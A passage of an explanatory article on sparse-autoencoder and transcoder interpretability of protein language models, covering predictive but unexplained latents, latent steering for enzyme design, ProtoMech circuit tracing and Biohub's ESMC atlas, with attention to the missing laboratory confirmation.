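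ESM-2 may still have deeper information about stability that this result does not show. Averaging favours latents that count amino acids, and the data cover 13 species that differ in both their typical amino acids and their typical melting temperatures, so a probe can improve its predictions a lot just by detecting which kind of organism a protein comes from. Researchers got more detailed results from a narrower dataset in *Mechanistic interpretability of fine-tuned protein language models for nanobody thermostability prediction*, a 2026 paper on nanobodies (small antibody fragments). They trained the protein model further on the task before applying SAEs, and found latents for disulfide bonds and other known stabilising factors, along with residues that nobody had previously linked to stability. Those residues are still only candidates, and the team had to interpret the latents by hand.

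### Predictive latents that nobody can explain

Predicting whether hamster cells can express a protein was the team's most practical task, because drug manufacturers rely on these cells, which cannot produce every protein. The two latents that best predicted success activate on long motifs near the ends of the protein chain, and the team could not identify the motif for the more predictive one. The latent that best predicted failure activates on a binding site for ATP, the molecule that supplies cells with energy. Adams and colleagues suggest that proteins that bind ATP may interfere with the host cell's metabolism.

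This is a guess, because proteins that bind ATP may also be hard to produce for other reasons, such as size or a complicated fold. If ATP binding is the cause, a mutation that disables the binding site should make the protein easier to produce. The team did not run this or any other laboratory experiment. It also reports that many of the latents for this task were hard to interpret.

The most puzzling latent, L28/3154, helps predict that a protein sits in the cell membrane. It activates mainly on runs of alanine, and the team could not explain why these are relevant. The preprint lists three possible explanations: a bias in the training data, a limitation of the SAE or ESM-2, or a mechanism that biologists have not yet discovered. Adams also included the latent in the announcement thread as an example of a predictive feature that is hard to interpret.

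Alanine's known chemistry seems at least as likely an explanation as a new mechanism. Proteins usually cross a membrane as a helix of water-repelling residues, and alanine is mildly water-repelling and readily forms helices, so a run of alanines might resemble a weak membrane segment. Before any laboratory work, it would be worth checking whether the latent reappears in an SAE trained on different proteins, and whether it still predicts membrane location when each group of related proteins is counted only once. Adams and colleagues warn that another training set could produce different features.

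In the paper's abstract, Adams and colleagues write that, for predictive features without a known function, "we hypothesize their role in unknown mechanisms". For L28/3154, they only raise this possibility and do not propose a mechanism. They go further in the ICML lay summary, writing that their work shows how studying a model's features "can lead to new biological discoveries". That is a reasonable hope, but their results do not yet demonstrate it. They are more careful in the preprint's discussion, where they concede that current biological knowledge limits their interpretations, some of which may be "incomplete or misstated", and call experiments on the unexplained features "a key next step".

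### From prediction to design

Other groups have mostly gone on to design proteins with predictive latents instead. *Sparse Autoencoders for Low-N Protein Function Prediction and Design* (2025) starts with much the same probe as the Columbia paper, fitted to a small number of sequences. It then uses the probe's weights to choose which latents to steer in ESM-2 to obtain better variants.

In *Sparse Autoencoders in Protein Engineering Campaigns*, a workshop paper at ICML 2025, researchers trained an SAE on ZymCTRL, a language model that generates enzyme sequences. They used a probe to find latents associated with high or low activity in alpha-amylase, an enzyme that breaks down starch. While ZymCTRL generated new sequences, they either set a favourable latent to its highest value in the training data (clamping) or set an unfavourable one to zero (ablation). A second network then predicted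 how active the new enzymes would be.

Clamping raised the median predicted activity from 1.045 to 1.139, on a scale where a reference enzyme scores 1. But only 11 of the 45 interventions had a statistically significant effect, and only four of those, all clamping, raised the median. Thirteen of the 45 used an older method without an SAE. So most latents that predicted activity were poor ways to control it, at least when changed one at a time. The activity values were also predictions, and the researchers left laboratory tests to future work.

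One reason for such failures may be that a probe finds latents that go along with a property, while the network computes its output from something else. Tsui, Talreja and colleagues (2026), in *Protein Circuit Tracing via Cross-layer Transcoders*, tried to follow the computation itself. Their system, ProtoMech, replaces the part of each ESM-2 layer that processes residues one by one, known as the MLP. It does so with transcoders, which take the MLP's input and predict its output. ProtoMech's transcoders are "cross-layer", which means that the latents a from all layers up to layer ℓ contribute to the predicted output ŷ of that layer:

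ŷ^ℓ = W^(1→ℓ) a^1 + W^(2→ℓ) a^2 + … + W^(ℓ→ℓ) a^ℓ + b^ℓ

Tsui and colleagues trained ProtoMech with a procedure similar to Adams's, using 5 million proteins from UniRef50, but on the smallest ESM-2, which has six layers and 8 million parameters. ProtoMech reached an average F1 of 0.82 in predicting protein families, 89% of the original model's 0.92. Transcoders that treated each layer separately reached only 0.50. In predicting the effects of mutations, ProtoMech recovered 82% of the original performance. They then searched for the smallest useful set of latents for each family. On average, 150 latents, under 1% of the total, were enough for an F1 of 0.73.

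Those percentages somewhat overstate the method's performance, because ProtoMech takes the outputs of attention from the real ESM-2. When Tsui and colleagues also computed attention from the reconstructed numbers, errors accumulated from layer to layer and performance dropped substantially. The circuits therefore omit the attention computation, which is presumably necessary for recognizing a two-part nuclear signal.

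The circuits contained recognisable biology, such as a latent that activates on the letters HRD, a motif that protein kinases need for their chemistry. Steering with these circuits beat steering with the separate-layer circuits in 71% of comparisons, but a neural network again scored the designs. A 2026 follow-up, *Circuit Tracing in Autoregressive Protein Language Models*, extends the approach to ProGen3, a model that generates proteins.

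### Biohub's atlas and the state of the laboratory evidence

The largest application so far comes from Biohub, the non-profit research organisation founded by Priscilla Chan and Mark Zuckerberg. Biohub, which hired the team from EvolutionaryScale, trained SAEs on ESMC, the successor to the ESM models that Adams studied. Its *ESMC Interpretability and the ESM Atlas* describes features that range from single amino acids to three-dimensional structure and catalytic motifs. These features help organise the ESM Atlas, a public map of billions of proteins. Biohub's *ESMC SAE Overview* is more cautious about what individual features mean. It says that training only encourages each feature to capture a single concept, and that a feature "may represent" a property such as a zinc binding site.

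In the atlas, Fanzor proteins from complex organisms appear close to TnpB proteins from bacteria, despite having very different sequences. Both cut DNA at a place specified by an RNA guide, and Rosetta Commons' *Biohub releases open source models that utilize evolution* suggests that the finding could eventually support new gene-editing tools. Biologists already knew that the two groups were related, so this is another rediscovery, but an impressive one because the connection would be easy to miss by comparing sequences alone.

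Biohub ran laboratory tests on proteins it had designed to bind five targets in cancer and immunology. Between 36% and 88% of the small binders worked, depending on the target, as did 15% to 29% of those based on antibodies. These results support ESMFold2, the structure predictor and design engine built on ESMC, but the experiments did not test any explanation derived from an SAE feature.

The move towards design also changes what safety checks a release may need. In their impact statement, Adams and colleagues mention possible uses in protein engineering and drug discovery, and foresee no immediate ethical concerns beyond those of machine learning research in general. This seems reasonable for a set of SAEs on a model that was already public. According to *ESMC 6B*, the description published with Biohub's newer and more capable model, Biohub set up a safety team and tested how far the model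 might help with specific kinds of misuse before it released the weights.

As of December 2026, no laboratory appears to have confirmed a mechanism that researchers first proposed from an SAE latent in a protein language model. Some groups have compared latents with existing experiments. *Decoding Loss-of-Function Variants with Sparse Concept Features of ESM-2*, presented at ICML 2026, covers latents that match known annotations, such as ATP binding sites. Proteins lost more function in laboratory assays when a mutation pushed such a latent below its normal activation at more positions. The SAE was not trained on those assays, which makes the agreement more convincing, but biologists had already labelled the concepts.

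Gujral, of the competing MIT study, also described discovery as a future possibility, telling MIT News that "when the models get a lot more powerful", researchers could learn new biology by studying the models' inner workings.

The nearest thing to a discovery comes from another kind of model, a network that detects Alzheimer's disease from blood samples. The interpretability company Goodfire examined the network and found that it relied mostly on the lengths of DNA fragments. Goodfire's *Life Sciences* reports that a simple classifier based on this pattern also worked on an independent group of people, and calls the result the first major finding in the natural sciences from reverse-engineering a foundation model. The test on the second group confirms that fragment length is a useful signal, but it doesn't explain why the disease would change fragment length.
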